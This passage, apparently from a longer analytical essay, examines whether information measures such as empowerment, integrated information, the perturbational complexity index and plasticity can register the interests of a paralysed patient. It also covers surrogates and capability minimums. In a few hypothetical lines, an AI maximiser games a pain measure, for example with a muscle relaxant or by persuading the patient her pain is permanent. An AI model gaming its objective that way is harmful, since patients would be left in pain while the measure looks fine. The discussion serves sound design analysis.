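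Heitzig and Potham expect the problem of who counts as human to arise in very large applications, but the ward in the example has only three people. They compare the problem to those in welfare theory, the branch of economics concerned with how to combine different people's wellbeing.

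## Could a different information measure capture a patient's interests?

The completely paralysed woman's empowerment is zero however heavily an AI weights it, but some other information measures are above zero for people who cannot act. An AI would need such measures both to find out who has interests and to rank a person's possible futures by how good they are for that person. Measures of brain activity already help to find people who are conscious but cannot show it. Ranking futures is much harder, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that information alone can do it.

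### Who is having experiences?

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with a physical system's effects on itself. The parts of a paralysed person's brain still affect one another, so the theory can attribute rich experience to someone with zero empowerment.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from features they think every experience has: it exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a single whole with definite limits, and has an inner structure. They then look for physical systems whose causal workings have matching features.

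Wholeness is the easiest of these to illustrate. Suppose two lamps are wired so that each takes on the state the other had a moment ago. Knowing the current state of both lamps then gives you 2 bits of information about their next states. If you cut the wires and make each lamp's next state random, you lose both bits. Now suppose each lamp simply keeps its own state. The present still gives you 2 bits about the future, but no wires connect the lamps, so you lose nothing by treating them separately. Only the first pair is an integrated whole. The theory's actual formulas compare every way of dividing a system and use a different measure of information. Its overall figure, Φ (phi), adds up the integrated information of all the parts and relations in the structure, and is meant to give the quantity of consciousness.

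Albantakis and colleagues do not treat will, the sense that an experience offers an opportunity to act, as essential to experience. They argue that experiences without it are conceivable, and that dreams, meditation and drugs can produce them. On this point the theory suits a paralysed patient well. But they also leave out affect, the mood that often colours an experience, so a high Φ would not show that anything feels good or bad to the patient.

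The larger difficulty is that nobody can calculate Φ for a patient. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, point out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has ever computed it for one. Its value depends on how one divides the matter into units, the length of a time step and what counts as a unit's state. Researchers have computed only proxies, which are inspired by the theory but do not approximate Φ. Barrett and colleagues also accept that the theory implies that at least rudimentary consciousness exists throughout space. They do not consider this a problem for the theory, but it would be a problem for an AI that counted everything with Φ above zero as a moral patient.

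### The perturbational complexity index

One of the proxies works well in hospitals. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) because doctors had no objective measure of consciousness that did not depend on a person's ability to interact with their surroundings. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, describe the procedure:

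1. A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the brain, which makes nerve cells near the coil fire.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response over many pulses.
3. Software estimates the currents in the brain's outer layer. For each place and each moment between 8 and 300 milliseconds after the pulse, it writes a 1 if the pulse clearly caused activity there and a 0 if not.
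4. A compression algorithm measures how many different patterns this table of 1s and 0s contains. The software then adjusts the result for the proportion of 1s, so that a large response does not score highly just for being large.
5. The doctors repeat the test at other places on the head where they can, and keep the highest score.

A response that dies out near the coil leaves a table full of 0s, which compresses to almost nothing. A slow wave that looks the same everywhere also compresses well. The score is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place.

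Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but having vivid experiences. Others were in deep sleep or under anaesthetics that abolish experience. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. This result slightly overstates the index's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same people.

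They then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate.

| Study | Minimally conscious patients above the cutoff | Vegetative patients above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Casarotto and colleagues (2016) | 36 of 38 | 9 of 43 |
| Sinitsyn and colleagues (2020) | 11 of 12 | 4 of 11 |

Sinitsyn and colleagues in Moscow applied the earlier cutoff to new patients, which is a fairer test, though a small one. Both teams missed few patients who showed signs of awareness. The index needs no cooperation from the patient, unlike the brain tests that ask people to imagine a movement.

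The high-scoring vegetative patients matter most here, and nobody can check the result by asking them. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four such patients. One had begun to show signs of awareness, and two had not improved. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and Cambareri, 2026) reported a single intensive care patient in whom the method detected possible signs of consciousness that other advanced tests had missed.

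A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, note that the pulse acts mainly on the surface of the brain and may produce no response over badly damaged tissue. In half of their patients, Sinitsyn and colleagues could stimulate only one place, which they acknowledge may have lowered some scores.

Barrett and colleagues add that the results do not strongly test what is distinctive about IIT, since weaker versions of it, and arguably rival theories, predict them too. This matters less to a hospital than to a theorist, because a test can work before anyone agrees why. But it does mean that the reason to trust the index is its results in the 150 people who could report their experiences, not the mathematics. Newborns cannot say whether they were dreaming, so no such benchmark can include them.

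The index would also be a bad rule for deciding whose interests count. Healthy people fall below the 0.31 cutoff in deep sleep, and so do most patients under a general anaesthetic, so an AI that applied this rule would ignore their interests during that time. Hospitals can still use the index to identify patients who look unconscious but may be listening or in pain.

### Turning the channel round

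Suppose the AI now knows that the paralysed woman is conscious. It still has to work out what would be good for her. Since she receives information but cannot send any, an obvious idea is to reverse the channel and measure the capacity from the world to her senses:

max over p(w) of I(W; S)

W is what happens to the patient and S is what she perceives. If she can distinguish eight conditions, four comfortable and four painful, the capacity of the channel from W to S is 3 bits.

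An AI maximising this number would have good reason to help her in some ways, such as cleaning her hearing aid and arranging a cataract operation, because both would let her tell more things apart. But it would object to a nerve block in a crushed leg, because the block stops the pain by stopping the leg from sending signals. The number is also the same whichever of the eight conditions she is in. It measures only her exposure to the world and, like the guardian's influence over her, can be as high for torment as for comfort, so eight distinguishable agonies carry as many bits as eight pieces of music.

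The score also depends on where the designer places the sensor. If S is the signal in the nerves of the skin, a patient under general anaesthetic keeps most of her score, because those nerves still fire. If S is what she consciously perceives, the designer needs a test for consciousness before calculating a score.

Another candidate is predictive information, which researchers have used as a drive for robots. It measures how much the present sensor reading reveals about the next one. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, write it as

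I(S now; S next) = H(S next) − H(S next | S now).

Predictive information, the mutual information between past and future observations, is high when a patient's life is varied but orderly, and zero when nothing ever changes or everything happens at random. The formula contains no actions, so a patient who can only watch may score well.

Plasticity is a third measure. Abel and colleagues define it as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions, the reverse of empowerment. A violinist in a jam session has empowerment when her playing changes what the others play, and plasticity when their playing changes hers.

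A person with zero empowerment can still have positive plasticity. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is positive whenever observations influence actions at any step, even if the actions achieve nothing. A patient who winces in pain has some plasticity even if nobody ever looks at her face, and so does a baby who cries from hunger in an empty house. But plasticity is zero for someone whose only possible action is to lie still, because it cannot exceed log₂ of the number of available actions per step, and log₂ 1 = 0.

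*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* confirms this in simulation. In a world with two states, an agent trained to maximise its plasticity ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger world, the same kind of agent could go to a room where its moves worked or one where every move landed it on a random square. It went to the random room because there it always had something new to react to.

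To compare the measures, suppose a patient winces in every painful hour and lies still in every comfortable one, and nobody responds to the wincing. The figures below are long-run rates in bits per hour.

| Her hours | Empowerment | Predictive information | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pain throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort and pain in strict alternation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
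| Long spells, each hour 90% likely to be like the last | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| A coin toss every hour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Constant comfort scores the same as constant pain on every measure, and some mixture of the two scores higher than either. An AI maximising predictive information would let the patient's painkiller wear off every second hour, and one maximising plasticity would toss a coin to decide whether to give it.

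Two conditions are very few. With eight comfortable ones, such as different music, visitors and views, a regular rotation would give 3 bits of predictive information without any pain. That would be a decent life for someone who cannot act, and better than lying in silence. But adding one painful hour to the rotation would raise the score to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in any environment that responds to an agent's actions without randomness. A baby whose carer always answered the same behaviour in the same way would therefore have no plasticity, although most people would call that carer dependable.

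### Counting changes inside the person

For someone who cannot even wince, the measure could use something internal in place of actions. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how much observations change an agent's internal state, such as its memory. Hadi calls this "cognitive plasticity", as opposed to behavioural plasticity, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, a report of a talk by Abel and the discussion after it.

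Measuring plasticity has advantages. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out in the discussion that many animals start life with high plasticity and low empowerment, and that this reverses as they mature. So a newborn would score near the top on plasticity, though near the bottom on empowerment. A conscious patient with total paralysis would also score above zero on plasticity, because she remembers what people say to her.

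But the measure counts how much an experience changes someone, and terrible experiences can change people a great deal. Waking up paralysed during surgery and being haunted by it for years changes a patient's internal state far more than sleeping through the operation. Hadi remarks that the framework lacks goals and rewards. In reply, Abel tentatively suggested marking reward as a special part of what the agent observes, but he thought reward would also have to exert some "normative pressure" on how the agent responds, and he had no full account of how.

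### What happens when the labels change places

The ties in the table are not an accident of these particular formulas. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result in November 2026 that explains them, although they were writing about goals rather than pain. They put four quantities in order, each no larger than the next:

- a floor, B, which they calculate from how reliably a person could attain each of a list of possible goals
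- "goal revelation", the number of bits that an onlooker who saw everything that happened would learn about which goal the person was pursuing
- the information that the person's actual actions send into the world
- empowerment

The floor comes from individual power, the measure of Heitzig and Potham. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, and individual power I, let x = 1 − 2^I / N. An onlooker who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true will be wrong at most a fraction x of the time. Then

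B = log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), and B counts as zero once x is as high as it would be for random guessing.

Someone who can reliably attain her goals must reveal them, and someone who reveals them must have some empowerment. Neither implication holds in reverse. Empowerment is the upper bound in this chain, so for a person with zero capacity the other measures are also zero, whether she is comfortable or in pain.

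A machine's response can reveal what a user wants without giving it to her. For example, a user might choose between a painkiller and the radio with an eye-tracker, and be equally likely to want either. Nine times out of ten the machine follows its wiring, and otherwise it does nothing. If a technician swaps the wires, she gets the radio when she asks for the painkiller. An onlooker who knows about the wiring can still work out her request whenever the machine responds, so the response provides 0.9 × 1 bit = 0.9 bits of information about her request with either wiring. The numbers come from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who use them for an abstract interface.

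| Eye-tracker | Goal revelation | How often she gets what she asked for | Floor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Wires swapped | 0.9 bits | Never | 0 bits |

The general result, labeled a proposition, is that no measure can guarantee attainment if it keeps its value when goals swap names. Such a measure has the same value in both rows, so any success rate it guarantees must also hold in the second row, which means it can guarantee no more than 0%.

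This is a worst case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations in which nobody had swapped anything and every outcome was a possible goal. The situations ranked in a fairly similar order by goal revelation and by empowerment, and on average the situation with the most goal revelation had more empowerment than 98% of the others in its group. They warn that they built the simulation so that neither kind of failure could occur.

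People who can act can also work around the swap. After two or three mistakes, the user would notice it and ask for the radio when she wanted the painkiller. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that relies on something similar. It also rewards the machine when the user's commands closely track the situation, on the assumption that people give more erratic commands through a confusing interface. A patient who cannot give commands can neither work around the swap nor show that it confuses her.

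### From goals to pain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not apply their result to suffering, so what follows is an inference from it. Suppose the paralysed woman has a 90% chance of relief and a 10% chance of pain in the next hour. If the two probabilities are swapped, the entropy of her next hour is still 0.47 bits and her empowerment is still zero. Entropy, mutual information, channel capacity and directed information are all calculated from probabilities, regardless of what the outcomes are, so no combination of them can distinguish the good prospect from the bad one. Individual power has the same limitation because of the neutrality axiom that Heitzig and Potham deliberately adopted.

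The inference is exact only if pain and relief can be swapped without changing anything else. In a real body they can't, because pain disturbs sleep and speeds up the heart. A measure that covered enough of the body or the brain would therefore give different values for the two.

A measure that scores a patient's states differently would still have to score the better ones higher. A woman in pain who wakes ten times has a more varied night than one who sleeps soundly, so a measure of variety would rank the bad night higher. Reversing the measure would rank the quiet night higher, but it would also rank a coma above a conversation.

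### Could good and bad feeling be structural?

The best reply is that the swap only exchanges the words "pain" and "relief". If a state is painful because of its structure, it stays painful under either name, and a good enough measure of structure would detect the pain. Several theories suggest this, and each has to explain what makes one structure better than another without assuming a list of preferred states.

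IIT is the most literal version of this idea. Albantakis and colleagues identify an experience with the cause–effect structure of the system that has it. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) holds that this structure determines how an experience feels "with no additional ingredients", and that Φ measures only the quantity of experience. If that is right, agony and relief have different structures, and someone with a complete map of the woman's brain could tell which she was feeling.

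Nobody has matched the feeling of pain to a network structure. Barrett and colleagues credit the theory with explaining why space feels spread out, in terms of networks connected like a grid, and why time seems to flow, in terms of networks connected like a one-way chain. They regard this as a notable achievement, and it does not require calculating Φ. Work on colour is still in progress.

Φ itself would be no use as a measure of welfare, since the theory allows an excruciating hour to have a higher Φ than a peaceful one. Researchers would need to find the structure that goes with pain, presumably by testing people who can say when they hurt, the same way they calibrated the complexity index. The preference would then come from those people's reports. A supporter of IIT can answer that the reports only help us find badness that was already in the structure. That may well be true, but an AI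 would still need an instruction to reduce that structure rather than increase it.

Active inference, a theory of how brains work, builds on a quantity called free energy. It measures, roughly, how badly an agent's internal model fits what its senses deliver. Chen and Prokopenko give the formula as

F = E_q[log q(w) − log p(s, a, m, w)],

where q is the agent's present belief about the state of the world w, and p is its model of how the world, its sensations s, its actions a and its memory m fit together. Free energy is always at least as large as the surprise of the sensation, −log p(s). In 2013 Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli proposed that feelings are good when free energy is falling and bad when it is rising. This needs no action, because free energy can rise or fall in someone who only perceives.

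The preference comes from the probabilities in the model. If the woman's model gives comfort a probability of 99% and pain 1%, comfort has a surprise of 0.01 bits and pain 6.6 bits. Swapping the two probabilities also swaps the surprises, and comfort becomes the outcome to avoid. Chen and Prokopenko state that the model includes the agent's prior preferences, and that active inference differs from purely intrinsic measures such as empowerment because it builds in external goals.

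Supporters would say that evolution, rather than a designer, supplied those preferences, but the theory then has to use "expect" in an unusual sense. A patient who has been in pain every day for ten years expects, in the ordinary sense, to be in pain tomorrow. If her model simply learned from experience, pain would stop being surprising, and an AI could reduce her free energy by convincing her that it would never end. To avoid this, the theory has to keep her expectation of comfort fixed whatever happens to her, which makes it a preference. Joffily and Coricelli's proposal has a further problem: unchanging agony would count as neutral, because free energy would be neither rising nor falling.

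A third approach starts from an agent's need to stay alive. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, argue that artificial agents should be vulnerable and mortal. An agent that drifts towards breakdown unless it acts always has a reason to keep itself going. In their view, this drive adds valence, a sense of good and bad, to the agent's time. They propose that the agent maximise its empowerment over long periods, because more options give it more ways to avoid breaking down.

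This makes the fewest assumptions of the three, since it requires only one preferred state, remaining intact. That preference isn't arbitrary, because creatures without it don't last. But it still comes from outside the information measure, and it fits these patients badly.

One difficulty is the definition of a terminal state, the condition that the drive exists to avoid. Christov-Moore and colleagues first define it as one in which an agent's sensors, actuators and way of choosing have all stopped working. The paralysed woman is not in that state, because she can see and hear. But they add that simulations can represent a terminal state as the inability to act, which again puts her in the same category as the dead.

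Another is their account of how self-preservation leads to care, which matters because they name eldercare among the uses they have in mind. They argue that an agent learns to protect others because its own long-term options depend on others who can still act. This gives it a reason to help a colleague with a broken leg, but little reason to help someone who will never act again.

The last case is pain that doesn't threaten the patient's survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues define an agent's health as its likelihood of staying intact over some period. For a patient with two days to live, the likelihood of staying intact for a week is zero with or without morphine.

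## What has to be added from outside information theory, and at what cost?

To help someone who cannot act, an AI needs a ranking of what could happen to her, from better to worse, and probabilities alone don't provide one. Designers could take the ranking from a model of what people usually want, a person who decides on the patient's behalf, a list of things everyone is owed, or a fixed rule about pain. Each of these requires facts or judgements that designers don't need when they use empowerment.

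### Guessing at goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power ranks guaranteed comfort and guaranteed pain equally because it gives every possible goal the same weight. They suggest exploring a middle ground between this neutrality and the assistance game, in which a machine infers a person's goal from their actions.

In the middle version, the AI starts out ignorant of the person's goals, forms beliefs about them, and replaces the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by those beliefs:

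I = log₂ Σ w(g) × C(s, g)^ζ

Here w(g) is the probability that the person has goal g, and C(s, g) is still her capability for reaching it. Suppose the paralysed woman has only two possible goals, being comfortable in an hour and being in pain in an hour, and let ζ = 2.

| Her next hour | Both goals equally likely | 99% likely that she wants comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Certain comfort | −1 bit | −0.01 bits |
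| A drug that works nine times out of ten | −1.29 bits | −0.32 bits |
| Certain pain | −1 bit | −6.64 bits |

(The scores are negative because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is never above 1.) With equal weights, the AI still counts the drug as a loss. With the 99% weight, the drug is worth about 6.3 bits, more than the 5 bits from the eye-tracker in the hospital example, so the AI would treat the woman's pain first.

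Her behaviour cannot supply the weights. By Bayes's rule, the AI multiplies its odds that she wants comfort rather than pain by the probability of her behaviour if she wanted comfort, divided by its probability if she wanted pain. She would lie still in either case, so this ratio is 1 and the odds never change, even if the AI starts out neutral.

The starting weights therefore have to come from other people. Heitzig and Potham expect to draw the list of possible goals from language models, which learn from statistical data what humans in general want, and a designer could take the weights from the same place. Those weights would probably be good enough to rank morphine above agony. They would work less well for a patient with unusual wishes, such as one who would accept a lot of pain to stay alert for her daughter's visits.

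The weights also measure how likely a goal is, not how much it matters. If the AI is 99% sure that she would like an itch to stop, stopping the itch is worth the same 6.3 bits as stopping agony. If it is only 95% sure that she wants the agony to stop, the drug is worth 3.9 bits and the eye-tracker ranks first again. A designer who wants severe pain to count for more than an itch has to add a scale of severity.

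Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could adjust how fast the AI learns about people's goals and how fast it unlearns them. Unlearning makes sense for people who change their minds, but if someone told the AI what she wanted and then lost the ability to move, it would slowly erase the only evidence of her goals.

### Letting somebody else decide

Hospitals already make choices for patients who cannot choose for themselves, usually through a surrogate. Under the substituted-judgement standard, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

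London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. They report wide support for substituted judgement when a patient cannot decide, and take this as evidence that help should follow a person's own values. Substituted judgement needs some record of those values, such as a signed statement or a sister's memory of what the patient used to say. It is more reliable for a patient under anaesthetic, who may have discussed the operation the day before, than for someone whose situation is new to everyone who knows her. In the Polish study of locked-in people with ALS, carers thought the patients more depressed than the patients said they were, and a surrogate who makes that mistake may give up on treatment too early.

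The best-interests standard needs no record of the patient's wishes, so it also works for newborns. But it requires a judgment about what is good for the patient, and two conscientious surrogates can disagree. One may think another month on a ventilator gives a baby a chance, while the other thinks it only prolongs the baby's distress.

The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities favours a third approach, supported decision-making. Article 12 requires states to recognise the legal capacity of disabled people on an equal basis with others and to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace systems in which others decide for disabled people with systems that help disabled people decide for themselves. When serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee asks for the best interpretation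 of their will and preferences instead of a judgement about their best interests.

This is close to what a good empowering AI would do anyway for a woman who can blink. It would find the signal, explain the choices and wait for her answer. A newborn has little will to interpret beyond wanting warmth, milk and relief from pain.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants surrogates to do more than protect people. In a 2009 article that Wasserman and McMahan quote at length, she argues that equal respect requires guardians to vote and serve on juries on behalf of citizens with cognitive disabilities, including those who cannot form any view about the candidates. If these citizens are left out, she writes, their interests "are not weighed in the balance". Much the same objection applies to an AI that adds up bits of empowerment.

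Wasserman and McMahan object that the proposal is inconsistent. A twelve-year-old understands more about politics than such an adult, but nobody gives the child a proxy vote. Hardly anyone thinks this insults the child's equal status, so equal status alone cannot require a vote.

They also doubt that the idea is coherent, because the surrogate's acts would not be the person's own. Moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys does not help her to move it unless she directs, contributes to or authorises the movement. Nussbaum concedes that a surrogate juror would have to use their own judgement, and that bringing the disabled person into the jury room would be pointless. What matters to her is that the person's name is in the pool and has an equal chance of being drawn. Wasserman and McMahan reply that this is an equal chance of being summoned, not of serving.

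The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis make a subtler proposal, in which a trustee works out an idea of the good life that fits one particular person, acting as a kind of artificial limb for her thinking. Wasserman and McMahan answer that the idea is still the trustee's work, however closely it fits the person.

Wasserman and McMahan deny that surrogates can give the most severely disabled people agency or political equality, but they accept that these people have some claim to help that protects their survival and comfort and enriches their lives. So a surrogate can tell an AI what would be good for a patient, and a judgment that fits the patient well may be enough for the AI's designers. But it would be a mistake to record the surrogate's choices as the patient's power, which is what the repair that counts a guardian's actions does.

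They add that the problem of agency is much smaller for someone who once had fuller abilities and left instructions, since a surrogate can carry out her will. Someone with a severe cognitive disability from birth has left no such instructions.

### Having things go as one would choose

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes controlling an outcome from having it go as one would choose. Empowerment measures only control. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) retells Sen's example of an unconscious patient who would have refused a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it for that reason, although they think this lowers the patient's chances of recovery. The patient controls nothing, but Sen holds that the patient's liberty is well served, because what happens depends on what the patient would have chosen.

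The philosopher G. A. Cohen had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people do well only by choosing and striving. Pettit uses the example to defend Sen. The accusation applies much better to an empowerment maximiser, which assigns no value to anything other people do for someone who cannot respond.

Pettit thinks that freedom in this sense requires more than getting what you want. You must get it because you want it, and you would have to get the alternative if you wanted that instead. Suppose a ward gives every paralysed patient the same dose of morphine. A woman who wants the morphine gets what she wants only by luck, because the ward would have given it to her even if she had preferred to be alert. To meet Pettit's condition, the ward has to find out which she prefers and be ready to act on either answer.

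The designer could measure in bits how much the ward's actions depend on her preference, but a ward that always did the opposite of what she preferred would score as high as one that always did what she preferred, as with the swapped wires on the eye-tracker. So the designer has to specify that the outcome should match her preference, not merely depend on it.

Pettit's other condition is harder to meet. He argues that a person's preference does not really decide what happens if the outcome depends on the goodwill of people who could withdraw it whenever they liked. Everything a paralysed patient gets depends on other people. Pettit allows that helpers can serve someone's freedom if they risk dismissal for ignoring her wishes, or if they act under an arrangement that she would change if it stopped working. The patient cannot dismiss anyone or change the arrangement herself, so a court, an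 inspector or a relative has to be able to do it for her.

The philosopher David Enoch argues that what a person would have agreed to can make a moral difference, and his first example is an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. He distinguishes two concerns within autonomy, sovereignty, which is roughly having the final say, and nonalienation, which is living in a way that fits one's deep commitments. A patient who cannot act has lost most of her sovereignty, but others can still give her a life that fits her commitments if they know what those are.

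### A minimum for everyone

Sen's wider idea of capability is more useful for people who have never formed preferences about treatment. He judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or getting about. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) compares two people who own identical bicycles but differ in their ability to move around because one is disabled. He adds that weighting different capabilities against each other is "inescapably evaluational".

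Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities to which everyone has a right, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, emotions, affiliation and play. The list also includes "control over one's environment", the entry that most resembles empowerment.

London and Heidari turn such a list into a test. They take all the ways of living open to a person and keep only those that reach a minimum level of every basic capability. An AI system must not act in a way that leaves the person with none of these.

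Their model covers adults who are competent to make their own decisions, but it can also be applied to the paralysed woman. Only one way of living is open to her at any time, the one her carers arrange, so she has zero empowerment whether she is comfortable or in agony. If severe pain falls below the minimum for bodily health, London and Heidari's set has one member when she is comfortable and none when she is in agony, so an AI that stopped her morphine would fail the test.

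The result depends on where the minimum is set. If it includes some control over one's environment, the woman's set is empty before the AI does anything, and the test cannot protect her. London and Heidari foresee such cases and let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, so that it does not require what a profound disability makes impossible. For people whose set is empty from the start, London and Heidari add only a minimal duty not to further impede access to basic capabilities. That duty alone would not require an AI to treat pain that began before the AI arrived.

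Somebody therefore has to decide how far to lower the minimum, and for which capabilities. Lowering it for control seems right, but lowering it for comfort because patients like her are usually in some pain would allow neglect to meet the standard. A minimum also doesn't determine which patient to help when two are below it and the ward has time for only one.

### When nobody knows whether she feels anything

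All of these additions assume that the patient has experiences. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch asks what to do when this is uncertain. He begins with Kate Bainbridge, who developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26. For about five months she had cycles of sleep and waking but did not respond to anyone. Staff gave her breathing and feeding tubes without explaining them, because they presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it was to have her mouth suctioned. "I tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain," she wrote. She could still act in this way, but nobody realized from it that she was conscious.

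Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. He proposes that doctors treat anything that would count as a sign of pain in a conscious patient as a sign of pain in an unresponsive one, and give pain relief whatever the diagnosis. Doctors then don't have to rely on the brain tests, which miss many conscious people. The proposal also reverses the burden of proof, because under empowerment a patient gets no help until somebody discovers that she can act.

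But "erring on the side of caution" can describe almost anything, from outrageously costly precautions to the tiniest gesture, as Birch points out in a piece for Oxford University Press (2024). He wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk. Numbing the skin before a minor procedure takes a few minutes and rarely harms anyone, so it is reasonable even if the patient is probably unconscious. A continuous infusion of a strong opioid is a harder case because it can hide the signs that a patient is waking up.

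Birch proposes that citizens' panels judge such cases by asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other decisions. The AI would then work from the outcome of a political process, and people would revise that outcome as the evidence changed.

His proposal on pain relief also relies on signs of pain. A completely paralysed patient cannot grimace, so her doctors would have to use indirect evidence such as her heart rate or the fact that an injury like hers usually hurts.

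### The hospital hour again

The simplest addition is a fixed rule applied before the calculation. Suppose the hospital AI must first relieve severe pain and only then maximise bits. Each of its three jobs still takes an hour.

| Hour | Bits only | Severe pain first, then bits |
|---|---|---|
| First | Eye-tracker, +5 bits | Pain relief, 0 bits |
| Second | Surgeon's options, +1 bit | Eye-tracker, +5 bits |
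| Third | Any other job that adds bits | Surgeon's options, +1 bit |

Under the rule, the conscious patient who cannot move gets relief in the first hour instead of never. The eye-tracker and the surgeon's help each arrive an hour later, for a total loss of 6 bit-hours. The AI also stops objecting to palliative sedation, because the 144 bit-hours the dying patient loses no longer count against ending severe pain.

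Giving pain relief strict priority takes a lot of the AI's time when pain comes back. If each treatment takes an hour and lasts four, one patient takes up a quarter of the AI's time. Four patients take up all of it, leaving no time to provide the eye-tracker.

A designer could instead count an hour of severe pain as a loss of k bit-hours, but would have to choose k on grounds outside information theory. Putting off the eye-tracker for an hour loses 5 bit-hours, so the AI would relieve the pain first only if k were above 5.

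The word "relieve" also needs a careful definition, because deep sedation and death both end severe pain. When several treatments would work, the AI can use empowerment to choose between them. A patient who can still act keeps more options after a nerve block than under sedation, so the AI would choose the nerve block. But the paralysed woman has zero bits of empowerment either way, so the AI would have no reason to keep her awake to hear her daughter's voice. A rule about pain leaves out everything else that matters to her, including company, music and not being bored. It would allow the radio to play at full volume all night unless somebody classed that as severe pain.

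The AI also needs a way of measuring pain, and a maximiser will exploit any weakness in the measure. If the AI scored pain by facial expression, a muscle relaxant would bring the score to zero without relieving any pain.

A patient who wants a clear head to say goodbye to her family should be able to refuse morphine, so the rule has to require only that relief be offered. When a patient cannot answer, a surrogate has to decide for her.

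Heitzig and Potham mention another way to combine two aims, using human power as a constraint on some other goal. A nursing robot could then pursue good care as long as it never let people's long-term power fall. This would stop the robot from being overbearing toward patients who can act, but it would again rule out palliative sedation. Heitzig and Potham warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy. A strict ban on severe pain would also be impossible to satisfy when two patients are in agony and there is time to treat only one.

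### What the additions cost

Every addition that helps the paralysed woman reduces empowerment's main advantage, which is that designers need not specify what is good for people.

One drawback, according to London and Heidari, is that people who judge what is good for someone else will often get it wrong. In their example, an adult child installs a monitoring system for an elderly parent. The child cares most about safety and the parent about privacy, so the system serves the child's values.

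A related drawback is paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. London and Heidari accept it when the helper knows what the person would choose, the person is missing a crucial fact, nobody can tell them in time, and the intervention is proportionate. Their example is pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. They think such cases are rare and advise against designing AI systems to act this way in general.

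Both costs look different for someone who cannot act. A wrong guess about the simulated walker in the grid experiment kept it from its goal, but a wrong guess about the paralysed woman does not stop her from doing anything. Even a wrong guess is better than the alternative, which is a machine that ignores her pain, not one that respects her choice. So the usual objection to paternalism has less force here.

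But the danger of undetected mistakes is greater. A patient who can speak will complain about the wrong drug, and someone will change it, but a mistake about this woman may last for years because she can't complain. This is a good reason to have outsiders regularly review decisions about such patients, and to keep looking for a signal that she can control, as an empowerment maximiser would.

People still disagree about who should set the AI's penalty for pain and its starting weights on goals. The candidates include the patient's family, her doctors, a court, a citizens' panel and the company that built the AI. If nobody settles the question, the company decides by default when it sets these values.

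### How sharply can one define the group?

A defender of empowerment can reply that these drawbacks are small because they apply to very few people. Nearly everyone can choose for themselves, so the AI can stay neutral about what is good for them and use a surrogate only for the rest.

Defining the rest as people whose empowerment is zero would exclude some who need help just as much. The patient whose yes-or-no detector is right 55% of the time has 0.007 bits, and nobody would make her pain relief depend on that. Raising the threshold to 1 bit would still exclude a patient who can use an eye-tracker to choose among 32 television channels, and so has 5 bits, but cannot ask for a painkiller.

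Competence to decide is a better test, and doctors and courts use it. It puts newborns in the group, along with people with dementia who have healthy limbs and a high empowerment score. But competence has no sharp boundary either. A person may be able to choose lunch but not weigh up an operation, or be confused at night and lucid in the morning. English law therefore tests capacity separately for each decision. Tests that depend on a response also tend to miss competence rather than overstate it, so an AI that relied on the brain tests would hand over to surrogates many people who could have decided for themselves.

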